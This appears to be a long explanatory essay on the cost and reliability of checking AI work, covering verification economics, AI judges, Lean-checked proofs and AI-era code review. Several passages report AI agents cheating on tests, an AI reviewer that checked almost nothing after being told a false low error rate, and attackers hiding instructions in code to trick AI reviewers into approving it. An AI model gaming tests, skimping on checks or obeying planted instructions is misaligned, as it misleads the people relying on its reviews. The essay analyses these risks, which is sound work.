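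Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI. Those who were better at working out what the AI knew got more from it, but were no better at solving problems alone. An employer's best specialist may therefore not be the best person to check the AI's work.

Checkers also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the experiments overlooked ways to help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were correct. AI explanations were associated with synergy when people received this feedback and with losses when they did not. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but someone who regularly finds out whether the answers were right can learn which explanations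 to believe.

Amin and colleagues propose training the AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce its overlap with what users already know. An AI for radiologists, for example, might point out the faint shadows they tend to overlook and flag few of the obvious ones.

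## What does checking cost, and can machines do it?

Having people check an AI's work is most worthwhile when errors are common, harmful and easy to find. As AI makes fewer errors, people should therefore check less of its work and concentrate on cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Machines can also do some of the checking. They do it best in mathematics, where a program can confirm every step of a proof, but a person still has to make sure that the proof establishes the intended claim.

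### When is a check worth paying for?

A check on a piece of AI work pays for itself if:

e × d × (L − r) > v

Here e is the chance that the work contains an error, d is the chance that the checker finds it, L is the loss if nobody finds it, r is the cost of repairing it, and v is the cost of the check.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI makes an error in 5% of its reports. A checker charges $30 a report and finds 60% of the errors. A missed error costs $2,000, and repairing one that is found costs $100. Checking then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,900, or $57 a report, which is more than the checker charges. If a better AI makes errors in only 1% of reports, the same check saves $11.40 and is no longer worth $30. It would be worth $30 only for reports where a missed error costs more than $5,100, up from $1,100 with the older AI.

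Rare errors are also harder to spot. Airport screeners, for example, miss rare threats more often than common ones. If the checker found only 40% of the better AI's errors, a missed error would have to cost more than $7,600 to justify the check.

The rule also leaves out the harm a checker can do by overruling correct work. Suppose the checker spoils 1% of the reports that were right. That is about 1% of all reports with either AI, but the checker fixes 3% of all reports with the older AI and only 0.6% with the better one. Checking the better AI's reports therefore makes them worse overall, even if the check is free.

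Checkers can also choose how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it means someone loses 600 minutes later. Each extra minute of checking is worth less than the last, because the longer the search finds nothing, the less likely it is that an error remains. The checker should stop when that chance has fallen to 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

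| Drafts in which the AI makes an error | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 16 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | Under 1 minute | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

In this model, better AI saves time but does not make the finished work more accurate until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. Making errors easier to find, for instance by linking each figure to its source, improves accuracy sooner.

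The model assumes that the checker knows how often the AI is wrong. If the AI errs in more than about 8.5% of drafts, a checker who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the extra errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A checker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. To show with 95% confidence that the AI errs in no more than 0.85% of drafts, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

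### What checking costs at work

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, is one of the few studies that directly measures the time and expense of checking AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, worth $361 at typical wages, and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a piece of AI work. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes to produce the work, but its output was better than the expert's only 39% of the time. If experts review every output and redo from scratch any that aren't better than their own, they work only 1.12 times as fast as they would without AI. With the older GPT-4o, they work more slowly than they would without AI.

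The same figures show how checking could become the main cost as AI improves. The first row below uses GPT-5's result and the other two are hypothetical.

| Outputs good enough to use | Total time per task | Share of that time spent reviewing | Speed compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 39% | 360 minutes | 30% | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 194 minutes | 56% | 2.1 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 96% | 3.6 times |

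Lijo points out that a 3.6-fold speed-up is the limit for any AI that takes as long as GPT-5 to do the work, if people review all of it at this pace. That is far below the hundredfold speed-up in OpenAI's announcement, which counted only the AI's time. However, the 109 minutes comes from graders seeing a task for the first time. Someone who reviews similar work every day would probably be faster, and few employers would redo an entire task because of one bad paragraph.

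Other studies timed people who used AI and let them decide how much to check its answers. On the brand task that researchers designed to mislead GPT-4, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes but were wrong more often. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. In the trial on patient management, by contrast, doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but gave better answers.

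The best-known evidence that checking is a burden is METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. According to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, this was largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Lijo reanalysed the trial's 246 tasks and found that AI might have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them, so the result is less precise than it sounds. In METR's follow-up in late 2025, nine returning programmers were about 18% faster with AI, though METR warns that the participants and tasks may not be representative.

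Press accounts have claimed more than these studies support. According to the headline of Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, errors are erasing any productivity gains. The piece is based on an article by Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, which the Kansas Press Association republished as *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026). But Feigh writes that the studies do not establish a universal "tax" on AI work. Noy and Zhang's trial is a counterexample, since the professionals in it wrote both faster and better with ChatGPT.

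Feigh explains why checking can be tiring. A writer usually knows when a draft is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Finding an error means correcting the work and checking it again. Research on AI suggestions has also found that people are less likely to fix an error they have noticed if fixing it takes more work.

Some of the work of checking can be shared. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every reader who wants to verify a paper has to reconstruct its argument, so a change that saves one reader a little work saves it for all of them. Dang and Nguyen recommend that a named tutor check AI-generated study materials once, before release, instead of leaving each student to do it. This takes the least work per student in large courses, where students' prior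 knowledge also varies most. Dang and Nguyen add that universities should count this checking as paid work and log it, so that they notice if tutors start to check less.

### Why firms might ship work that nobody has checked

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will limit what the economy can gain from AI. In their model, tasks run from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty for AI, and the two costs of task i are:

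Cost to automate = i / K

Cost to check = w × t / S

K is the scale of computing and the knowledge it can draw on, w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is how long it takes to find out whether something worked, which may be milliseconds for a program that won't compile but years for an investment in a new company. As computing grows, the first cost falls towards zero while the second stays the same.

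Firms automate a task when AI costs less than the wage, and have people check it when the check fits their budget. Suppose AI can cheaply do 40% of all tasks and people can afford to check 50%. If AI improves until it can do 80%, and nothing else changes, at least 30% of all tasks will be ones that AI does and nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call this region the "runaway risk zone". The magazine's coverage of rents could include all four kinds of task:

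| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap for AI to do | Plotting ten years of rents | Predicting which districts will be affordable in ten years |
| Expensive for AI to do | Interviewing tenants at home | Winning a secretive landlord's trust |

Hiring better experts may not make checking cheaper. A veteran who checks twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour makes each check 50% more expensive. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of checkers to shrink because of what they call the "missing junior loop" and the "codifier's curse".

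Firms have a reason to release unchecked work even when checking would be worthwhile overall, because other people may bear most of the harm. In the earlier illustration, a check was worth $57 and cost $30. If the firm bears only $500 of the $2,000 loss, the check is worth $12 to the firm, less than the $30 it costs, so the firm skips it. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work won't pay extra for it, and careful sellers then lose business to careless ones. Catalini and colleagues propose stricter liability and compulsory insurance. Firms would then bear more of the loss and be willing to spend more on checking.

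This model is theoretical and has little calibration to data. It takes wages and checking budgets as given, and its charts use illustrative numbers. The argument about incentives is convincing without estimates from data, but the forecast of an ever-wider gap needs them to be convincing because it depends on how fast each cost changes.

The formula for the cost of checking also leaves out how often the AI is wrong. If AI becomes reliable enough at a task, it may be sensible for a firm to stop checking, and more unchecked work would then not mean more harm. But better AI could also add to the work of checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that more capable models help researchers verify results but also produce more interconnected material, sometimes in fields the researchers don't know well.

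Catalini and colleagues' most important assumption is that human time will continue to limit checking. They consider using AI to check AI, which would get cheaper as computing grows, but argue that this creates false confidence because the checker shares the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Their model includes a large penalty for this, but they assume its size rather than measure it. Whether people remain the bottleneck therefore depends on how well machines can check, which varies widely between methods.

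### Tests and AI judges

The simplest machine check is a test that compares the output with something a person specified in advance. For the rent chart, a program could confirm that every plotted value matches the source data. Tests are cheap to repeat, so a firm can run them on every piece of work, while few firms could afford to have people check it all. But tests detect only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for, so a program can pass them all and still contain a security hole. Agents also sometimes cheat. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of December 2026 found cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

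AI judges can assess work that is hard to test, such as a legal memo or a slide deck. Patwardhan and colleagues built one that picked the better of two pieces of work on the same task. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The AI judge was much cheaper, because an expert needed more than an hour for each comparison.

A difference of only five points doesn't show that the AI judge is nearly as good as an expert at finding errors. Experts often disagree about these tasks because of taste, and choosing the better of two reports is different from noticing that both contain the same wrong figure. The pattern of mistakes also matters, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many tasks, while repeated failures to notice the same kind of fault do not.

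Suppose an AI makes an error in 5% of reports and a judge catches 90% of errors. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, only 0.5% of reports go out with an error. Now suppose half of the errors come from a blind spot that the judge shares. All of those get through, along with a tenth of the rest, so 2.75% of reports go out with an error. A second judge with the same blind spot would reduce this only to about 2.5%.

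AI judges may also be too lenient. One passed far more of GPT-5.5's freelance projects than human evaluators did. It may have missed the same faults GPT-5.5 missed, or it may have applied lower standards. A firm could find out which by comparing judges built on different models and having people check a random sample of the work the judges accept.

AI reviewers can also fail because of what people tell them. Lijo had a version of Claude review short financial briefs written by another AI, some of which contained one planted wrong figure. Claude could look up any figure in the company's accounts. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. When Lijo truthfully told it that 30% of the briefs contained an error, it missed no errors. When he falsely told it that the rate was 3%, it usually looked nothing up, and 22.5% of the briefs went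 out with a wrong figure.

The reviewer could find the errors, and it corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed one. Warning it to treat claims about the other AI's record as unverified made little difference, because it often repeated the warning and then checked nothing. The experiment tested only one reviewer, and real errors may be subtler than planted ones. Still, an AI judge that starts with too favorable a view of the AI it reviews may check very little.

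Machine checking costs money too. In a separate comparison, Lijo had a cheaper model write briefs and a stronger one review them. The cheaper model made no mistakes of its own, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone.

### What a formal proof settles

Formal proof is the most reliable kind of machine check. Lean, the system behind many recent results, is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and it doesn't require anyone to understand it.

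A proof may run to many thousands of lines, but a reader who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement and the definitions it relies on. Catalini and colleagues use the term "easy verification" for cases like this, where people can confirm a result without knowing how the AI found it.

Lean can't check whether the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no three positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive" when writing it in Lean, the resulting statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could disprove that statement in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but Fermat's Last Theorem would still be true.

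Definitions can cause subtler trouble. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, since these can't be negative, so a formula that looks familiar may mean something unexpected. In advanced subjects, a statement can depend on long chains of definitions, and spotting a mistake in them takes someone who knows both the subject and Lean. AI can help here too, for instance by deriving simple consequences that would look wrong if a definition were faulty, but the final test is whether the definitions match what people meant.

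Lean also can't check whether a result matters. A computer can produce endless true statements that nobody has any reason to read, such as equations giving the product of two arbitrary thousand-digit numbers.

Few professions can use this kind of check on most of their work. At the magazine, a program can confirm that the average rent follows from the data, but nobody can formally define what makes a quotation fair to the tenant. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science* lists other parts of checking a research paper, such as finding unstated assumptions and deciding whether the methods suit the question. Authors who use Lean must state their assumptions, and the program checks that the conclusion follows from them, but it does not check whether the assumptions are true of the world.

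### The mathematics of autumn 2026

AI solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science within about three months. November brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. For three other results, it is clear how machines and people shared the checking:

| Result | When | How it was checked |
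| --- | --- | --- |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how long certain logic problems take to solve, is false | October | A Lean proof, followed within days by simpler proofs from researchers |
| Multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps | October and November | Outside researchers re-proved the faster method, and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean |
| The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, about shapes that resemble a sphere, is false | December | OpenAI proved the main result in Lean |

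Three pieces describe these results: Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*, Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human input.

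In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder reported that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in the previous six months. That was more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Counterexamples can be easier to find than general proofs, but they made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

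The count covers only problems that mathematicians had already written about, and AI companies had good reason to target the famous ones, so it does not measure how well AI poses new problems.

These results are also evidence that human time does not always limit checking. Lean could check the proofs at a rate mathematicians could never have matched while reading with the care a major result usually receives. People could not speed up the work of understanding the proofs nearly as much.

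### What mathematicians still do

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using their field. AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. Tao, one of the signatories, published their declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

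The medallists argue that for a long time, nobody could solve a famous mathematical problem without new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that someone understood more than before. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. An AI can now produce a solution without anyone going through that process. They also complain that companies rush to announce results, leaving no time to write them up properly or credit the earlier work they build on.

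The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but not every leading mathematician agreed with it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that there is a crisis but doesn't accept that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians seek understanding to solve problems and others do the reverse, and Gowers thinks the field has benefited from having both. A correct answer from an AI gives the first group much of what they wanted, though it may also take away the work they most enjoyed.

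Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, objects more strongly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and ran to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians may have to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, but the example is fair, because people relied on proofs they had not personally understood long before AI.

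Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* of November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Part of the difficulty is that being named as an author means both getting credit for the idea and answering for mistakes. Claude may have had the idea, but it can't take responsibility for a missing citation the way a mathematician with a reputation to lose can.

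By the end of 2026, people had given up some parts of mathematical work and kept others:

| Part of the work | Human role | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posing the problem | Creator | Mostly mathematicians, at least for the famous problems |
| Finding the proof | Creator | Increasingly AI |
| Checking each step | Validator | Lean if someone has formalised the proof, otherwise mostly people |
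| Checking that the formal statement is the intended one | Validator | Mathematicians, with help from AI |
| Deciding whether the result matters | Critic | Mathematicians |
| Simplifying the proof and connecting it to other work | Creator and critic | Mathematicians, increasingly with AI |
| Answering for the published result | Validator | People and companies, with the rules in dispute |

Mathematicians keep these roles for different reasons. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, or nobody will know what the AI has proved. Their role in simplifying proofs and connecting them to other work is less secure, because AI could also learn to write good explanations. The medallists make a strong case that people should understand mathematics, but that doesn't show how many mathematicians a university or government will pay to do so.

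The reason for expert work can change quickly, as it did for Gowers's research group in Cambridge. The group had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove such theorems without insights from that research, which has removed one of the project's main motivations. Gowers still thinks it is worth understanding how people find proofs.

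## What happened to software engineers once AI wrote most of the code?

Software engineers whose firms adopted AI agents submitted much more code, spent more of their time reviewing it, and finished somewhat more software. The largest study found no clear effect on how many people those firms employed. Engineers now disagree about whether people should still read code before a firm uses it or whether tests and AI reviewers are enough.

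Most software teams combine their work through pull requests. An engineer proposes a change to the shared code, a colleague reads it and comments, and the engineer revises it until the colleague approves. The engineer then merges the change.

### How much of the code AI writes

AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In a talk reported in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang of OpenAI described building ChatGPT's advertising product with no human-written code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI sells Codex and paid for this research, but there is little doubt that its staff rely on agents.

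Some firms that don't build AI models have gone almost as far. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026. The label doesn't show how much of each pull request a person rewrote.

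At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and the amount of code in each change roughly doubled. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests to open-source AI projects by mid-2026. The true share is probably higher, since AI-written code often carries no label.

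### Why METR could not repeat its trial

In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it was making them faster. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is out of date.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. But METR (2026) considers the results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

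Suppose AI cuts the time a developer needs by 10% on one task and 90% on another. If the developer submits only the first, the trial will measure a saving of 10%. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Developers who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and new recruits were 4% faster, but both results could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. The developers who refused turned down paid work on tasks they chose themselves, which also suggests a larger gain. But their refusals are weak evidence of speed, because the first trial showed that developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them.

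### More code, but not as much more software

Researchers have since turned to company records, which cover people who would never agree to work without AI. The largest such study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), uses data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks what engineering teams do. The data include code submissions, calendars and the tasks that teams mark as finished.

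Firms adopted AI agents at different times. Chen and Stratton measured how each firm changed after adopting them, then subtracted the change over the same months at firms that had yet to adopt. This method works if both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the adoption date depended partly on how long security and legal approval took. The method would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they were about to expand.

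A November 2026 revision added newer data, and Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | About 700,000 workers at 718 firms | 720,542 engineers at 655 firms |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code after adopting agents | 30% more | 44% more |
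| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Finished tasks | No clear change, and at most 12% more | 13.7% more, a borderline result |

In the November figures, firms finished about 16% fewer tasks per pull request than before. For the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which could have explained the drop.

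Chen and Stratton found that review became a bottleneck after firms adopted AI agents. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Reviewers also left 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%, while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

Other steps can also hold up a release. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's Claude Code, said that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but that verification, code review and security do. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research which similarly found that developers with AI write much more code but do not release as much new software, because people still do the later steps.

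Companies that sell programming tools have also published figures, but these are weaker evidence because the companies benefit from particular results. For example, O'Reilly cites data on 28 million runs of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code. Activity surged on code still in development, while the amount reaching the main version was flat or falling. This agrees with Chen and Stratton, but CircleCI's customers are not a random sample, and the company sells tools for relieving this kind of bottleneck. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on what practitioners have published online, and its sources include Cognition's review of its own coding agent, Devin.

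The August version found no clear effect on employment. Chen and Stratton could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. AI could therefore have reduced firms' engineering staff by a tenth without the study detecting it. An average also can't show whether firms hired fewer young programmers.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If people keep reviewing at the current pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These forecasts depend heavily on the model, but the difference between them explains why firms are keen to review code faster.

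### What one company did with twice the code

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year, and gave them AI tools with no spending limit. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
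| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

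The gain did not differ clearly between junior and senior engineers, unlike in many earlier trials of chat assistants. It varied more with the age of the code. Developers' output rose by 44% in codebases the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. Newer codebases also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

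The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Together, the figures imply that the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Yet the share of changes the company had to undo did not rise.

This looks like the opposite of Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers took longer and commented more. The difference may lie partly in the firms. As Woodruff notes, firms that pay to analyse their engineers' work are probably more disciplined than most, while the company in He and colleagues' study had told its staff to merge more.

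The results also depend on whether researchers count comments per change or per line. *Comprehension Audits* counted comments per thousand lines of code and found that by June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many on AI-assisted pull requests as in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Because the changes are longer, a reviewer can write more about each change and still give less attention to each line.

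### What reviewers look for now

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 Microsoft developers, most of whom did unusually large amounts of reviewing, then surveyed 2,590 others. Of the 322 people who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as a change's design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. With so few answers to these questions and a survey response rate of about 9%, the exact percentages could be some way off.

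Reviewers welcome part of the shift, because AI tools remove many small mistakes before a person looks at the code, which leaves more time to ask whether the change is a good idea. But reviewers also skip details because there is too much to read. When asked how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said more often than before and 19% said less often. One interviewee said that colleagues in a hurry want an approval rather than a review.

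Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change based on who wrote it, so a respected colleague's code got less scrutiny than an intern's. This works less well when the colleague may not have read the code. Survey respondents said that engineers were more often unable to explain their own changes. They also said that descriptions of changes had improved, so AI has made some of a reviewer's work easier.

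Reviewing code has become less useful for teaching and more tiring. Among respondents, 62% agreed that their exchanges with the people who submitted the code felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee complained of just passing comments back to a language model. Reviewing was also more draining than before for 56% of respondents, while 24% disagreed.

AI reviewers have helped, but they have not eliminated the backlog of code awaiting review. About 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and most of those asked thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it were slightly more likely to have trouble keeping up, perhaps because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try it. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

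The remedy respondents most often found helpful was expecting authors to check their own work before asking anyone else to. This takes the author some time, but it may spare a colleague from having to work out what the author never understood.

### The case for reading the code

In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) calls review "the most leveraged skill in software right now", because the hard part of engineering has moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. Some practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) thought firms should test job applicants on reviewing code instead of writing it. Chen and Stratton's data support these opinions. After firms adopted agents, a larger share of changes needed revision, but bug reports per developer did not rise significantly.

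Woodruff concludes that reviewers were catching the extra mistakes. This is reasonable, but the study has no data on serious failures such as outages. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that AI-written changes had caused outages at the engineer's company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code.

Good reviewers are also hard to replace. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew that part of the code, and a new hire needs time to learn it. Engineers keep this knowledge up to date partly by reading changes. A Microsoft engineer who had built an agent to help with reviews was reluctant to let it work alone, because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

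### The case for stopping

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that firms should no longer require a person to review most code changes. Studies from before AI agents found that reviewers mostly commented on style and small improvements and seldom caught deep logic errors. AI can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain a subtle mistake, and a tired reviewer will approve them because the tests pass. Monperrus would have independent agents check the code instead. People would step in when an agent was unsure, when a change was risky or involved a new kind of design, or when the law required a named person to answer for it.

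Some companies have gone further. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, the Debian project, which produces a widely used operating system, requires a person to review every change.

Monperrus presents no new data, but Meta has tested part of the idea on a large scale. Its system, called RADAR, decides which changes can go ahead without a person's approval. For most AI-written changes, it works like this:

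1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting.
2. A model trained on past changes estimates the risk of an incident, and only changes below a set level of risk continue.
3. A language model reads the change. It must classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
4. An approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

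Some AI tools must also go 60 days without causing an incident before RADAR accepts their changes. Meta releases new code to a small share of its systems first and monitors them, so that engineers can quickly undo a change that goes wrong.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put more than 331,000 of them into use. Those 331,000 caused incidents a fiftieth as often as other changes, and engineers undid them a third as often. But RADAR was meant to pick safe changes, so most of this difference could have existed without its review. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents about a fourteenth as often as the flagged ones, even before any review.

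The time savings are also uncertain. Changes that went through RADAR spent 35% less time in review than those that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR cut the total time to finish a change by "over 330%", which is impossible, since a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

The company that doubled its output provides better evidence that firms can leave more changes to AI reviewers. Its share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, while the share of changes it had to undo stayed flat. But the rate of reversals is a crude measure of quality, because a change can work well today and make the code harder to modify next year, and engineers may take months to notice a security hole.

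AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. Monperrus also concedes that attackers can trick an AI reviewer into approving code by hiding instructions in it, and that researchers have not found a complete defence.

### Which changes need a human reader?

StrongDM allows no human review and Debian requires it for every change. Monperrus takes a position in between and would still have people review risky changes. Since checking is worthwhile only when errors are likely, serious and easy enough to find, the right amount of human review should vary between projects. Osmani contrasts a lone developer who has no users yet with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. If the lone developer's program breaks, nobody else is affected. The team could lose users, and it also works with old code, where AI most often misses important context, according to the Microsoft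 interviewees.

An example from Microsoft could support either side of the debate over whether human expertise is still needed. An AI agent fixed one problem in a mail program but introduced another that would have affected how people view their mail almost all of the time. The team noticed only after merging the change. Human review had not caught the mistake, but the engineer who described it did not say whether an AI reviewer would have.

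A firm could settle much of this for its own code by randomly assigning low-risk changes to a person or an AI reviewer, then comparing incidents, security holes and the cost of later changes over a year. Without such a test, managers may not know whether faster approvals are a good sign. Woodruff points out that approval time falls both when engineers learn to understand changes faster and when they stop trying to understand them.

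### Flaws waiting for repair

AI has become very good at quickly finding security flaws in existing software, but people still limit how fast those flaws get fixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found, which the security firm VulnCheck reviewed in November 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total had a confirmed fix.

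Maintainers have to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix that does not break anything else, and release it. Users then have to install the new version. AI can draft the fix, but someone who knows the software may still need to review it. Monperrus notes that contributions to open-source projects already wait weeks for review.

If AI reports 100 flaws a week to maintainers who can repair 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week. If the AI starts finding twice as many flaws and nothing else changes, the backlog grows by 180 a week.

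The ledger is a snapshot and may overstate the delay, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed some flaws before anyone updated it. But an unrepaired flaw is dangerous even if the maintainers keep it secret, because an attacker with a similar AI model may find it too.

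## Is AI's creative work as good, and who chooses among it?

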